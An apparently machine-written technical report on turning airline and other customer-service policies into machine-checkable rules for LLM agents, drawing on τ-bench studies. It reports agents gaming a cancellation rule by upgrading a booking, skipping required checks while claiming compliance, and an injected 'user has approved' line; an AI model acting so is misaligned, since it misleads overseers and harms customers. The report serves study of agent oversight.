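# Machine-checkable policies for dialogue systems: writing domain rules, verifying them and measuring their coverage

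## What a machine-checkable policy for a dialogue system is

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to get something done, such as booking a flight, returning a parcel or explaining a bill. Current systems are usually built on a large language model. At each turn, the model either writes a message to the person or issues a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function such as looking up a reservation or cancelling it. The function's result goes back to the model, and the conversation continues. Researchers call this kind of system an agent. The ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results is called the trace.

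The organisation that runs the agent has rules about what it may say and do, usually written in prose for human staff. A machine-checkable policy restates as many of those rules as possible in a formal language, so that a program can check from the trace and the company's records whether the agent kept each one. A policy schema consists of the formal rules and the declared vocabulary of types, facts and actions used to write them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call a requirement verifiable if one can prove that the agent's actions satisfy it. A ban on cancelling a trip that the passenger has partly flown meets that standard, but an instruction to refuse "anything unsafe" does not until somebody defines "unsafe".

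In this report, "policy" always means the organisation's rules. This is close to its meaning in "conversation policies", which researchers on software agents were formalising long before language models. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, a policy is the learned function that picks an action in each situation. When Hong and colleagues searched the literature for agent benchmarks, they had to screen out papers on robotics and reinforcement learning, where both "agent" and "policy" mean something else.

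In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot's reply contradicted the company's written rules. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. The chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out such requests after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. The ruling relied on very little doctrine specific to AI, and a legal commentary on Mondaq points out that it does not bind courts in the United States. The correct rule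 was already on the linked page, but nothing checked the reply against it. Because the harm came from a message rather than a tool call, a policy has to govern messages as well as actions.

### Rules as statements of what must hold

A procedure lists steps, such as asking for the booking number, opening the record, looking at the date and asking for confirmation. A declarative rule states only what must hold, for instance that the agent must not cancel a booking unless the customer has agreed to it. It does not specify how or when the agent gets that agreement. Declarative rules suit conversation because customers answer questions out of order and change their minds, and a procedure would have to anticipate every turn. They also suit checking, because a separate program can test the condition without knowing how the agent reached its decision.

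Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a force. The trigger is the event that causes the rule to be checked, typically a tool call or message that the agent is about to send. The conditions are the facts that must be true or false at that moment. The force is whether the rule obliges, forbids or permits an action, which is easy to get wrong in prose. "Bookings under 24 hours old can be cancelled" grants a permission but leaves open whether older bookings can be cancelled, while "only bookings under 24 hours old can be cancelled" forbids cancelling older ones.

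### The running example

The example for everything that follows comes from the policy of an invented airline that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, wrote for a test of customer-service agents. In simplified form it has five rules:

1. Verify the customer's identity before anything else.
2. Cancel a booking only if the customer made it less than 24 hours ago, the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business, or travel insurance covers the customer's reason.
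3. Never cancel a booking once the passenger has flown any leg of it.
4. Before any change to a booking, cancellation included, list the details and get an explicit yes.
5. Do not offer compensation unless the customer asks for it.

| Rule | Trigger | Condition | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens or changes a booking | The customer has proved their identity | Obliges the agent to verify first |
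| 2 | The agent proposes to cancel | At least one of the four grounds holds | Permits; forbids if none holds |
| 3 | The agent proposes to cancel | The passenger has flown a leg | Forbids |
| 4 | The agent proposes any change | The customer has said yes to the listed details | Obliges the agent to ask first |
| 5 | The agent drafts an offer of compensation | The customer has not asked for any | Forbids |

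Four of the rules bear on a single cancellation, and together they amount to one condition:

cancel only if verified AND confirmed AND NOT flown AND (recent OR airline-cancelled OR business OR insured-reason)

If a passenger booked a business-class ticket this morning and has already departed on the first leg, the booking satisfies rule 2 in two ways. It still fails because rule 3 is outside the brackets.

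Unlike the simplified version, the original airline policy requires only a user id; the identity check comes from the benchmark's retail policy. The original also requires a transfer to a human agent when a customer has already flown a leg, and it ties compensation to membership level, insurance and cabin, with sums of 50 or 100 dollars per passenger. Its confirmation clause covers any action that updates the booking database, but the bracketed examples omit cancelling, which rule 4 names. The four grounds in rule 2 follow the wording of the benchmark's second edition. The first edition expressed them as a chain of "otherwise" clauses sorted by cabin, but the two versions allow exactly the same cancellations.

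### Why a rule in the prompt is not enforced

The quickest way to give an agent these rules is to paste them into its prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation starts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the second edition of the benchmark, uses a template that tells the model to always follow the policy and then inserts the whole document. The rules are then part of the input and only shift the probabilities of the model's next words. Nothing checks the model's choice before it reaches the booking database. The airline policy itself warns the agent that the API, the interface through which tools reach the database, does not check the cancellation rules, so if the model calls the cancellation tool on a trip that has already been flown, the trip is cancelled.

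Policy text in the prompt does affect how a model behaves. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. Better models also break fewer rules. Hong and colleagues found that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-bench runs that violated a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. But 20% is still high for an airline, and even a lower rate would leave some violations, so ruling out an action altogether requires a check outside the model.

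The organisation also cannot rely on the agent's own account of whether it complied. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark on following long instruction manuals, reports that some agents skipped a required verification and others ran it but ignored the result. Nearly every failed run still ended with a confident statement of compliance.

Some tools do contain checks of their own. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counted 32 validation checks in the retail tools of τ²-bench and 18 in the airline tools. He found unclear clauses in both policies, but these affected seven airline tasks and no retail tasks, because the retail tools rejected the doubtful calls before any agent could benefit from them. The airline's rules are also more complicated, as Cao concedes, so comparing the two domains cannot show how much of the difference is due to the tools.

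### How τ-bench and τ²-bench test rule-following

In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. It follows a hidden instruction that sets the customer's identity, wishes and preferences, and it never sees the agent's tool calls. The agent has the policy document and a set of tools, and can read or change the database only through those tools. The airline domain has 50 tasks over 2,000 reservations, and the retail domain has 115 tasks. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until, in their judgement, the policy allowed only one final state of the database, which makes runs easy to score. A run earns 1 if the database ends in that state and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as a price, and 0 otherwise.

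One success says little about an agent that will meet the same request thousands of times. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With n trials of a task and c successes, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task with three successes in four trials scores 0.75 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2 and 0 at k = 4. The older measure pass@k, common in tests of code generation, asks for at least one success in k attempts and would give the same task full marks at k = 2. On retail tasks GPT-4o scored about 61% at k = 1 and under 25% at k = 8. Had every task carried the same 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have come up only about 2% of the time, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost always and others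 rarely.

Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent must talk the customer through a repair. At k = 1, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. They also had annotators check conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. The annotators found mistakes in 47% of airline conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. These mistakes made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. An airline score therefore includes some failures that no agent could have avoided.

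Scores have since risen substantially. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the series, released *τ³-Bench*, a corrected and enlarged edition on which text agents that reason before answering score about 85%. Part of the increase over the early figures comes from repairs to the tasks.

An agent can score highly without following every rule. Yao and colleagues noted that an agent can earn full marks after changing an order without asking the customer to confirm. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted near misses, in which the outcome is right but the agent skipped a look-up that the policy requires. For a plain agent, these made up 25.4% of the successful changes in passing airline runs and 47.6% in passing retail runs. Scoring can also fail an agent that answered correctly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining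 flights cost. The agent correctly answered 708 dollars, but the scorer failed it for not including the figure 1628.

### Three things to verify

Instead of comparing final databases, a formal check could examine the rule set itself before any conversation takes place. Cao went through the airline and retail policies clause by clause, without looking at any traces, and found 17 points where the text supports more than one course of action, 15 of them in the airline policy. Failed runs later confirmed five of the 17.

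A program can also check a single proposed action. When the agent asks to cancel a booking, for example, the program looks up whether the passenger has flown a leg and whether one of the four grounds holds, then allows or blocks the call. Checking rules 2 and 3 requires little more than the booking record, the time and the customer's reason.

The whole conversation has to be checked as a separate object, because the order of steps matters and so does leaving one out. Rule 4, for example, depends on an earlier yes, given in answer to a list of details. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) describes a workflow that permits only a direct fetch from a product catalogue, and an agent that searches before it fetches. The product description it returns is correct and each call may look harmless, but the sequence breaks the workflow's contract.

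One airline run in *Soteria* (2026) involves all three. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, upgraded one of them to business class and then cancelled both, and τ²-bench gave it full credit. *Soteria* faults the run because the agent didn't check for flown segments before cancelling, and because it used the upgrade to get around the cancellation rule. A check on the cancellation call alone would find a business-class booking and let rule 2 pass; only the trace shows that the agent had made the booking eligible by upgrading it. This is less clearly a violation than *Soteria* suggests. The airline's policy lets customers change the cabin of any unflown reservation and cancel any unflown business booking, and no clause forbids upgrading in order to cancel. Cao treats a similar case, upgrading a basic economy ticket in order to change its flights,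 as a gap in the policy, and reports that the maintainers of τ³-bench resolved it in opposite ways for two tasks. No check on actions or traces can settle the question, so someone at the airline has to decide and add the missing rule to the policy.

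## Deciding which rules a machine can check

A policy document mixes instructions with facts and explanations, often in the same paragraph. Before writing formal rules, someone has to split the text into single requirements. For each requirement, they must then decide what evidence would show that the agent met it and whether a program could read that evidence.

### Splitting the text

A workable unit is one condition with one remedy. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) splits the rules for an in-car assistant this way. Under one rule, when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is more than 20% open. The trigger is turning on the air conditioning, the condition is that a window is more than 20% open, and the remedy is closing that window. If the rule also required the assistant to tell the driver, that would be a second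 requirement, because the assistant could close the windows without telling the driver.

Rule 2 of the airline example is one requirement with four alternative conditions, any of which is enough to allow a cancellation. If they were four separate requirements, every cancelled booking would have to be recent, cancelled by the airline, in business class and insured. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for compiling written policies into small programs, therefore has a language model split a rule into conditions and then write code that recombines them into exactly the original rule. Each condition that needs a judgement must also include its own definitions and exceptions, because the classifier that evaluates it receives nothing else.

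Exceptions are easy to lose when a policy is split into separate rules. The airline policy bars changes to basic economy flights, but another sentence, which Cao quotes beside it, allows a cabin change on any reservation as long as the flights stay the same. On its own, the first sentence would block an upgrade that the second allows. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, split the same document by hand and avoided this problem by wording the first requirement as a ban on changing the flights in a basic economy reservation.

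How finely to divide a policy into rules is partly a matter of choice, and it affects every percentage computed afterwards. Kang and colleagues drew 43 requirements from the 167 lines of the airline policy. Hong and colleagues treated each sentence as a candidate and kept 51 of 120. Overlapping rules also inflate such counts. The list of 43 includes a ban on compensating uninsured regular members who fly economy. It also includes a rule that only silver or gold members, insured customers and business passengers may receive compensation. Since every member is regular, silver or gold, and every cabin is business or some form of economy, the two rules are equivalent.

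### Sorting by evidence

Sorting a requirement means asking where the evidence lies and whether reading it takes interpretation. There are four possible results:

- Background information requires nothing of the agent.
- A program can settle the requirement, because the trace or the company's records hold values that it can compare, count or look up.
- The requirement needs a judge, human or model, because the evidence is there but somebody has to interpret it.
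- Neither the trace nor the records hold the evidence.

It is better to sort conditions than whole rules, because one rule can fall into several groups. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Comparing two dates settles the deadline, but whether a conflict is material remains a judgement. The airline's rules split up in the same way:

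| Part of the policy | Evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds take 5 to 7 business days | None needed | Background |
| Rule 1: identity verified first | Result of an earlier verification call | Program |
| Rule 2: recent, airline-cancelled or business | Booking record, flight status, clock | Program |
| Rule 2: insurance covers the reason | Booking record and the customer's words | Program for the insurance, judgement for the reason |
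| Rule 2: the reason is true | Outside the conversation | Not visible |
| Rule 3: no leg flown | Booking record | Program |
| Rule 4: details listed, customer agreed | The agent's message and the reply | Judgement, unless the customer presses a button |
| Rule 5: customer asked for compensation | The customer's messages | Judgement |

The table includes a condition that the written rule doesn't state, that the customer's reason is true. A customer who claims to be ill may be lying, and the trace would not show it. The airline can ask for a medical certificate, which creates a record to check, or accept the customer's word. In the second case, the formal rule should refer to the reason the customer gave.

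Kang and colleagues left the refund sentence out of their list because it is background, but it is still useful for checking. An agent that promised the money in two days would be misstating the policy, much as Air Canada's chatbot did, and a checker could catch the error only by comparing the message with that sentence.

Rule 4 needs judgement because customers agree in many different words. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in agent traces, gives recognising equivalent forms of "yes" as an example of a semantic check and checking for valid syntax as an example of a mechanical one. It recommends explicitly separating the two classes so that a suitable mechanism handles each.

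A rule that requires judgement can seem checkable by a program because it names a field. One rule that Rhodes took from a deployed credit agent forbids setting the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A program can read the field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only show what the agent recorded. Rhodes therefore accepts a program check only if it reads fields that the agent cannot write. By that standard, a "customer confirmed" parameter in a cancellation tool would not prove that the agent followed rule 4.

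Rhodes also tested whether language models can do the sorting. Two Claude models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labelled 832 conditions from six sources as either settled by a fixed procedure or requiring judgement. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on text from the EU's AI Act and from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

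On the credit agent's rules, all four models erred towards calling conditions checkable by program. Of 24 conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o labelled 71% as checkable, and Claude Opus, the most cautious model, labelled 29%. A newer reasoning model, which Rhodes added later, reached 92%. This error is more dangerous than the reverse, because a condition wrongly given to a judge only causes an unnecessary model call, while one wrongly given to a program can let violations through unreviewed. Keeping only the conditions that all four models called checkable helped, but 17% of those still needed judgement.

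Twenty-four conditions from one agent is a small sample, and a language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory texts. However, Rhodes had a person sort 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers, and agreement on those rules was also low, at 0.34 to 0.48. A policy with fifty requirements is short enough for people to sort by hand, and this evidence suggests they should.

### When the conversation is the only evidence

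Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) applied a narrower test in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*. They had GPT-4.1 write 300 policies for chatbots in 30 industries and kept only prohibitions that a reader could verify from the text of the conversation. A rule failed if checking it required a database, or knowledge of the outside world or the system's internals. A ban on discussing specific legal cases passes, but rules about storing data between sessions, answering within two seconds or giving medical advice only with a physician's authorisation fail. A language model applied the test, with instructions to reject a rule when unsure, and 1,100 rules remained. The prompt for writing the policies had asked for eight to ten prohibitions in each, so probably fewer than half survived.

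For the airline, the rules that pass this test are nearly the opposite of those a program with database access can check. Rule 3 fails because the evidence that a leg was flown is in a booking record, and the chatbots in the suite have no tools. Rule 5 passes because the request and the offer both appear in the text, but Hong and colleagues class it among the requirements that no program can enforce.

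The filter was also less strict than its designers intended. Its examples of verifiable rules include a ban on "inappropriate language" and a duty to redirect "complex questions", although the prompt for writing the rules forbids subjective words such as "appropriate". Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that some surviving rules may depend on outside knowledge. Verdicts can also be unreliable even when the evidence is visible. On a sample of 26 responses, two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.73, but with the model that judged violations at only 0.51.

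### Most agent benchmarks state no checkable rules

Requirements can be sorted only if somebody has written them down. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed benchmarks for agent security and safety to see how often this happens. They searched a preprint server for papers from January 2022 to March 2026, using keywords drawn from 15 papers they already knew. The search left 413 papers, and GPT-5-nano removed 112 that proposed no benchmark. One author had independently labelled 100 of the papers, and the model's labels agreed with those at a kappa of 0.88. The group reviewed the remaining 301 by hand and kept 80.

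Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 (61%) have no stated requirements. Another 19 (24%) have only goals with undefined key terms, such as "unsafe" or "private". Five have verifiable rules that apply to the agent in general, two have them only for particular tasks, and the remaining five could not be classified. AgentHarm illustrates a missing requirement, since agents are expected to refuse to help forge a passport but are never instructed to put safety above the user's request.

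Unwritten expectations can also contradict each other. In CRMArena-Pro, a test of sales assistants, the agent gets two almost identically worded questions about whether a lead qualifies given recent discussions. To pass both tasks, it must refuse one question on privacy grounds and answer the other, so no single written rule would fit both.

All five benchmarks with general verifiable rules test agents that work in one domain. This makes sense because an airline agent, for example, has only a few tools, so someone can go through them and decide what the agent must not do with each. But 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks lack such rules. The review covers what researchers write down, and companies may do better with their own agents, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They also checked 61 more candidates found through citations, and none had general verifiable rules.

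### How much of three policies a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues then asked how many written requirements a program could enforce. Four of the five suitable benchmarks concern customer service, so they took only the airline policy of τ²-bench from that group. They added CAR-bench, whose in-car assistant has 58 tools according to *TRACE* (2026). For a third domain, they had to generate a policy. They had hoped to write one for each domain-specific benchmark that lacked general rules, but conflicts like the one in CRMArena-Pro would have forced them to change the benchmarks' labels.

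The researchers chose MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. Its prompt asked for verifiable rules but did not mention enforcement. To cover more hazards, the researchers ran an automated version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering, which produced 5,138 candidate requirements. They drew 205 of these at random, sorted them into ten clusters and had a model condense the clusters into 77 requirements, from which they drew 20. Splitting the compound ones gave 43, and removing duplicates left 38, which brought the policy to 88 rules with the first 50. Automation kept the researchers from steering the policy towards their own conclusion, but it also meant that no medical expert shaped it.

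The group first set aside sentences that only inform, requirements that the agent's conduct cannot fulfil and, in the medical policy, rules that the available tools made impossible. They then looked for a way to enforce each remaining requirement with one or more of six kinds of check:

| Check | How it works | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Code tests a tool call before it runs | The customer owns the ticket |
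| Schema constraint | Code rejects output of the wrong form | Every output is a valid tool call or a message |
| Temporal logic | Code tests the order of events | No other tool runs before authentication succeeds |
| Information flow | Code tracks where data may travel | Other passengers' data never reaches the agent |
| User confirmation | Fixed code, not the model, asks for consent | The customer confirms before a cancellation |
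| Response template | Fixed text replaces the model's wording | A standard summary follows a cancellation |

A program could enforce 42 of the 51 requirements in the airline policy, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in the medical policy, or 93 of 126 (74%) overall. API validation alone covered 81%, 65% and 47% of the enforceable requirements, respectively. With schema constraints, confirmations and templates added, the simple checks covered 88 of the 93. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which much of the research on agent guardrails concentrates on. Some ordering rules were outside the sample, including Rule 1 of the running example, which comes from the retail policy that the study did not include.

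"Enforceable" is a broader category here than "checkable from the trace" because it includes rules enforced by user confirmations and response templates. These use a button or a fixed message to replace a step the model would otherwise perform, rather than testing what the model did, so they help only if the company is willing to add them.

Kang and colleagues' result differs from the airline figure partly because they considered a check that uses only the arguments of a tool call, while Hong and colleagues let the check look up the record. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of their 43 requirements are beyond the more limited check. One is the ban on cancelling a flown booking, because the call to cancel does not include the flight's status. According to their labels, ten of the 29 need only a lookup, and the other 19 depend at least partly on the dialogue. A program with access to the database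 could therefore check 24 of the 43 requirements, or 56%. It could also enforce some of the 19, such as the limit of one tool call per turn. The rest of the gap cannot be explained exactly, because the two lists divide the document differently.

Hong and colleagues caution that the 74% comes from a small number of benchmarks, that the medical policy was machine-written, and that benchmark rules may differ from those companies care about. They call the figure a conservative lower bound because they may have missed other kinds of check. But when they built the checks for a later experiment with running agents, they left out ten of the 34 medical checks because these required knowledge they did not have, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. Without those ten, the total is 83 of 126, or 66%.

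Some of the airline checks also rely on information that the agent supplies. For the ownership check, the group added a user id to the cancellation tool and compared it with the ticket owner's id. An agent that had already opened the booking might copy the id from there, and the check would pass even if the customer had never given it. Rhodes tries to prevent this by accepting only fields that the agent cannot write.

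### The requirements that resisted

The 33 requirements that no program could enforce fall into four kinds. Some concern tone, such as the requirement that a medical assistant remain neutral, and whether a response meets them depends on how a reader interprets it.

Some rules forbid the agent to make things up. The airline policy, for example, bars any information that neither the customer nor the tools provided. A program can compare a quoted price with a tool result, but it has no general way to find every claim in free text and trace each to a source.

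Temporal logic works for requirements to follow a procedure when the steps are tool calls. It fits less well when the steps take place in conversation. The airline agent, for example, must obtain the customer's details before the details of the trip, but a customer may give both in one sentence, in either order.

Rules of the last kind look precise but take common sense to apply. Hong and colleagues give the example of the compensation rule, where somebody has to decide what counts as an explicit request. "I want a voucher" clearly does and "this is a disgrace" probably does not, but "what are you going to do about it?" is ambiguous. For all four kinds, they suggest using a model as the judge, which will sometimes be wrong.

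### Rewording the compensation rule

An organisation can sometimes replace a vague rule with one that a program can enforce. For compensation, Hong and colleagues propose what they call a weaker but more precise version: "Block compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word 'compensation'".

A program can test this with one string comparison, but the new rule is not equivalent to the old one. It wrongly keeps the tool locked when a customer writes "I would like compensation for this", because the reply contains other words. An agent can also unlock the tool by writing "type 'compensation' if you want a voucher" and waiting for the customer to comply, although the original rule forbids that unprompted offer. The new rule governs only the tool, so the agent can still promise money in a message.

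A stronger version of a rule demands more than the original, so that meeting it guarantees the original is met. Hong and colleagues give the example of the order of steps in a booking, which they would enforce by dividing the work among sub-agents that run in sequence. The airline could treat compensation similarly by taking the certificate tool away from the chat agent and adding a "request compensation" button that starts a separate agent. No certificate could then go out without a request, but the airline would have to build and maintain the second agent, and customers who ask in the chat but never find the button would get nothing. The chat agent could also still promise compensation. Blocking every message that contains "certificate" or "compensation" would prevent some of those promises, but it would also stop the agent from explaining why a customer does not qualify.

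The airline could also keep a rule that requires judgement but make it narrower. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen conversations against a policy, has a checklist that rules out words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" and requires criteria on which two annotators would agree. Following that approach, the airline might write, "The customer has asked for money, a voucher or another benefit because of a cancelled or delayed flight." This rule covers requests in any wording, but a model has to apply it, so the airline loses the guarantee.

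More detailed wording can also lead models to agree on the wrong answer. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and worked examples to the sorting instructions, the models disagreed on far fewer conditions from the regulatory texts. But they were right on only 58% of the conditions where they newly agreed, compared with 89% of those where they had agreed without the additions. The experiment tested sorting rules rather than applying them, but it is a good reason to test more detailed wording against human verdicts before relying on it.

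The harm from a wrong verdict on rule 5 depends on the clauses around it. The full policy that Barres and colleagues use also limits who may receive compensation and how much, and it requires the agent to change or cancel the booking before compensating a customer for a delayed flight. A program can check these conditions from the records and the trace. If it does, an unrequested certificate costs the airline at most 100 dollars per passenger and goes to a customer who would have qualified by asking.

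## Defining the facts that rules refer to

A formal rule can use only words that somebody has declared. Rule 3 of the airline example needs names for the booking, the act of cancelling it and the number of legs the passenger has flown. Each fact also needs a definite source, so that a program can find its value when the agent proposes to cancel.

The vocabulary consists of types, facts and actions. A type is a kind of thing, such as a customer or a booking. The simplest fact is a predicate, a named condition that is true or false of given things, such as "this booking is insured". Other facts have a number, a time or an item from a fixed list as their value. Actions are the tool calls and messages that a rule can allow or block. An action's arguments are the values the agent fills in, such as the booking number in a request to cancel. Fact extraction means deciding from the trace which facts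 hold at a given moment.

### Choosing the predicates

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had to build such vocabularies before they could translate Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic. They drafted a first version by hand from a few pilot rules, had a language model extend it to the rest, and corrected the result after each round. Statutes need a large vocabulary, and theirs had close to 200 predicates. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, needed only 34 for the three domains of τ²-bench.

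The main principle of Amrollahi and colleagues is that each predicate should express one concept. For the airline, a bad predicate would be:

`cancellable_within_24h_and_unflown(b)`

A better version splits it into two quantities, where `b` is a booking and `t` a moment in the conversation:

`hours_since_booking(b, t)`
`legs_flown(b, t)`

The bad predicate combines one ground from rule 2 with the ban in rule 3, so a rule about business-class bookings could not reuse it. It also includes the 24-hour limit in its name. Amrollahi and colleagues avoid this by declaring the measured quantity as a function that returns a number. The limit then appears in the rule, as `hours_since_booking(b, t) < 24`, and the airline can raise it to 48 without changing the vocabulary. Separate facts also make it easier to find out why a check blocked a call it should have allowed.

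Their other principles keep predicates reusable. An action and its qualifiers get separate predicates, so the airline would declare `cancel(b)` and `cabin(b, t)` instead of `cancel_business_booking(b)`. Related things share one type with a list of kinds, because if business and economy bookings were separate types, an upgrade would change a booking's type in mid-conversation. A long list of names, such as the protected species in wildlife law, becomes a single predicate, and the rules do not list its members. Only facts that can change take a time as their last argument.

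The time argument lets the airline specify details that the prose leaves vague. The 24 hours in rule 2 could run until the customer asks to cancel or until the agent makes the cancellation call, and the difference matters if the conversation starts five minutes before the deadline. The airline could also write the rule missing in the *Soteria* case, where the agent upgraded a booking and then cancelled it as business class. It would require that the cabin was already business when the conversation began.

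A rule can be translated inconsistently if the vocabulary lacks a predicate it needs. Amrollahi and colleagues tested their translations by turning each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. For 26 rules, there was at least one test setting in which no repair method made the two logical versions agree. One recurring cause was a missing predicate, for which the two translations used different substitutes.

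*NOMOS* has a similar problem with an airline rule. It enforces the ban on changing basic economy bookings by applying the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` to the tool that updates a reservation's flights. But that tool also changes the cabin, which the policy allows if the flights stay the same. In a sample of refusals from otherwise successful runs, all 15 that came from this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin. Yu and colleagues count four of these as false refusals; in the other 11, a model reviewer objected to the attempted changes on different grounds, such as the price. A predicate comparing the flights in the call with those in the record would have distinguished cabin changes from flight changes.

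### The vocabulary of the airline example

In the table, `c` stands for a customer, `m` for a message and `a` for a proposed action with all its arguments.

| Entry | Value | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open(b)`, `change(b, details)`, `cancel(b)` | Proposed action | 1–4 | Tool name and arguments |
| `compensate(c, amount)` | Proposed action | 5 | Tool name and arguments |
| `send(m)` | Proposed action | 5 | The agent's draft message |
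| `owner(b)` | A customer | 1 | Database result |
| `identity_verified(c, t)` | True or false | 1 | Result of a verification call |
| `hours_since_booking(b, t)` | Number | 2 | Database result and clock |
| `airline_cancelled(b, t)` | True or false | 2 | Database result |
| `cabin(b, t)` | Basic economy, economy or business | 2 | Database result |
| `insured(b)` | True or false | 2 | Database result |
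| `stated_reason(b, t)` | Health, weather, other or none | 2 | A model's reading of the user's words |
| `legs_flown(b, t)` | Number | 3 | Database result |
| `details_listed(a, t)` | True or false | 4 | Fixed text, or a model's reading of the agent's message |
| `confirmed(a, t)` | True or false | 4 | Button, or a model's reading of the user's words |
| `compensation_requested(c, t)` | True or false | 5 | A model's reading of the user's words |
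| `offers_compensation(m)` | True or false | 5 | A model's reading of the draft |

Without the entry `owner(b)`, rule 1 would let a customer who had proved her own identity open somebody else's booking. Each fact also needs an existing source. The airline domain of τ²-bench has no tool that verifies identity, so `identity_verified` could never become true there and rule 1 would block everything. The example therefore assumes a lookup like those in the retail domain, which find a customer by email address or by name and postcode.

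Some policies also need facts about which earlier messages and tool results may have affected an action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) record these facts in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, so a rule can block an email that depends on both a confidential file and an untrusted document. None of the five airline rules needs such facts.

### Which sources to trust

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that their system will stop every action the formal rules forbid, but only if the facts supplied to it accurately describe what happened. If a fact is wrong, the system can apply the rules correctly and still make the wrong decision.

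A customer may say that the airline cancelled the flight, that the ticket is insured or that she booked it last night. If the checker accepted such claims as facts, anyone could satisfy a ground in rule 2 just by claiming it. The airline has records of all three, so the rule should refer to those records, and the customer's statement should only be a reason to look them up.

*TOD-ProcBench* (2025), a test of whether models follow customer-service procedures, also separates claims from facts. It has one action for checking a customer's claim against the system and another for verifying identity. The agent should verify identity right after the customer supplies an account id, email address or phone number, so supplying them does not count as verification.

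However, only the customer's own words or clicks can show whether she agreed, what she asked for and which reason she gave. This is why the reason is named `stated_reason` in the table.

The agent's own statements are a poor source for these facts. *NOMOS* takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, because an attacker can plant a sentence such as "the user has approved this transfer" in a document that the agent reads and then repeats. Tool arguments show what the agent proposes to do, but they fail Rhodes's test for evidence because the agent writes them. Tool results are more trustworthy, though not in every field. The cabin in a booking record comes from the airline's system, but a free-text note in the same record may contain text that a customer dictated.

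A fact may also be missing because nobody has looked it up, and checkers handle this case in different ways. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, any fact the checker cannot derive counts as false. If the agent never retrieved the booking, "the passenger has flown a leg" would count as false and rule 3 would not stop the cancellation. Their airline rules prevent this by requiring the agent to retrieve a booking before cancelling it.

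*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. The system allows a call if some values for the unknown facts would make it acceptable, so a missing fact makes the call more likely to pass. To limit this, the system lists the values that the checker must fill in first for each tool. *NOMOS* blocks a call when a fact that would permit it is missing, but allows the call when the missing fact would forbid it. With a checker like *NOMOS*, the airline should word rule 3 as a requirement that the record shows no flown legs.

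### Public records instead of intentions

Researchers met a related problem when designing rules for software agents that negotiate with each other. The message standards KQML and FIPA defined a message's meaning by the sender's state of mind, which nobody else can inspect. In *Protocol Conformance for Logic-based Agents*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2003) instead base meaning on a conversation state that all parties can verify. They judge whether an agent follows the rules by its utterances, regardless of how it produced them.

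By that standard, `confirmed(a, t)` is true if the customer answered yes to the listed details, even if she was distracted and did not mean it. `offers_compensation(m)` depends on the wording of the message, not on why the agent wrote it. A checker could not enforce a ban on "trying to get around the cancellation rule" because it has no record of intent, but it can check the rule about the cabin at the start of the conversation using only the trace and the booking record.

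The vocabulary also has to define what silence means. Endriss and colleagues point out that conventions differ. In a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts, silence means that nobody has accepted yet, but in some argumentation protocols it counts as consent. Rule 4 requires an explicit yes, so `confirmed` stays false if the customer changes the subject or does not reply.

### Facts that exist only in language

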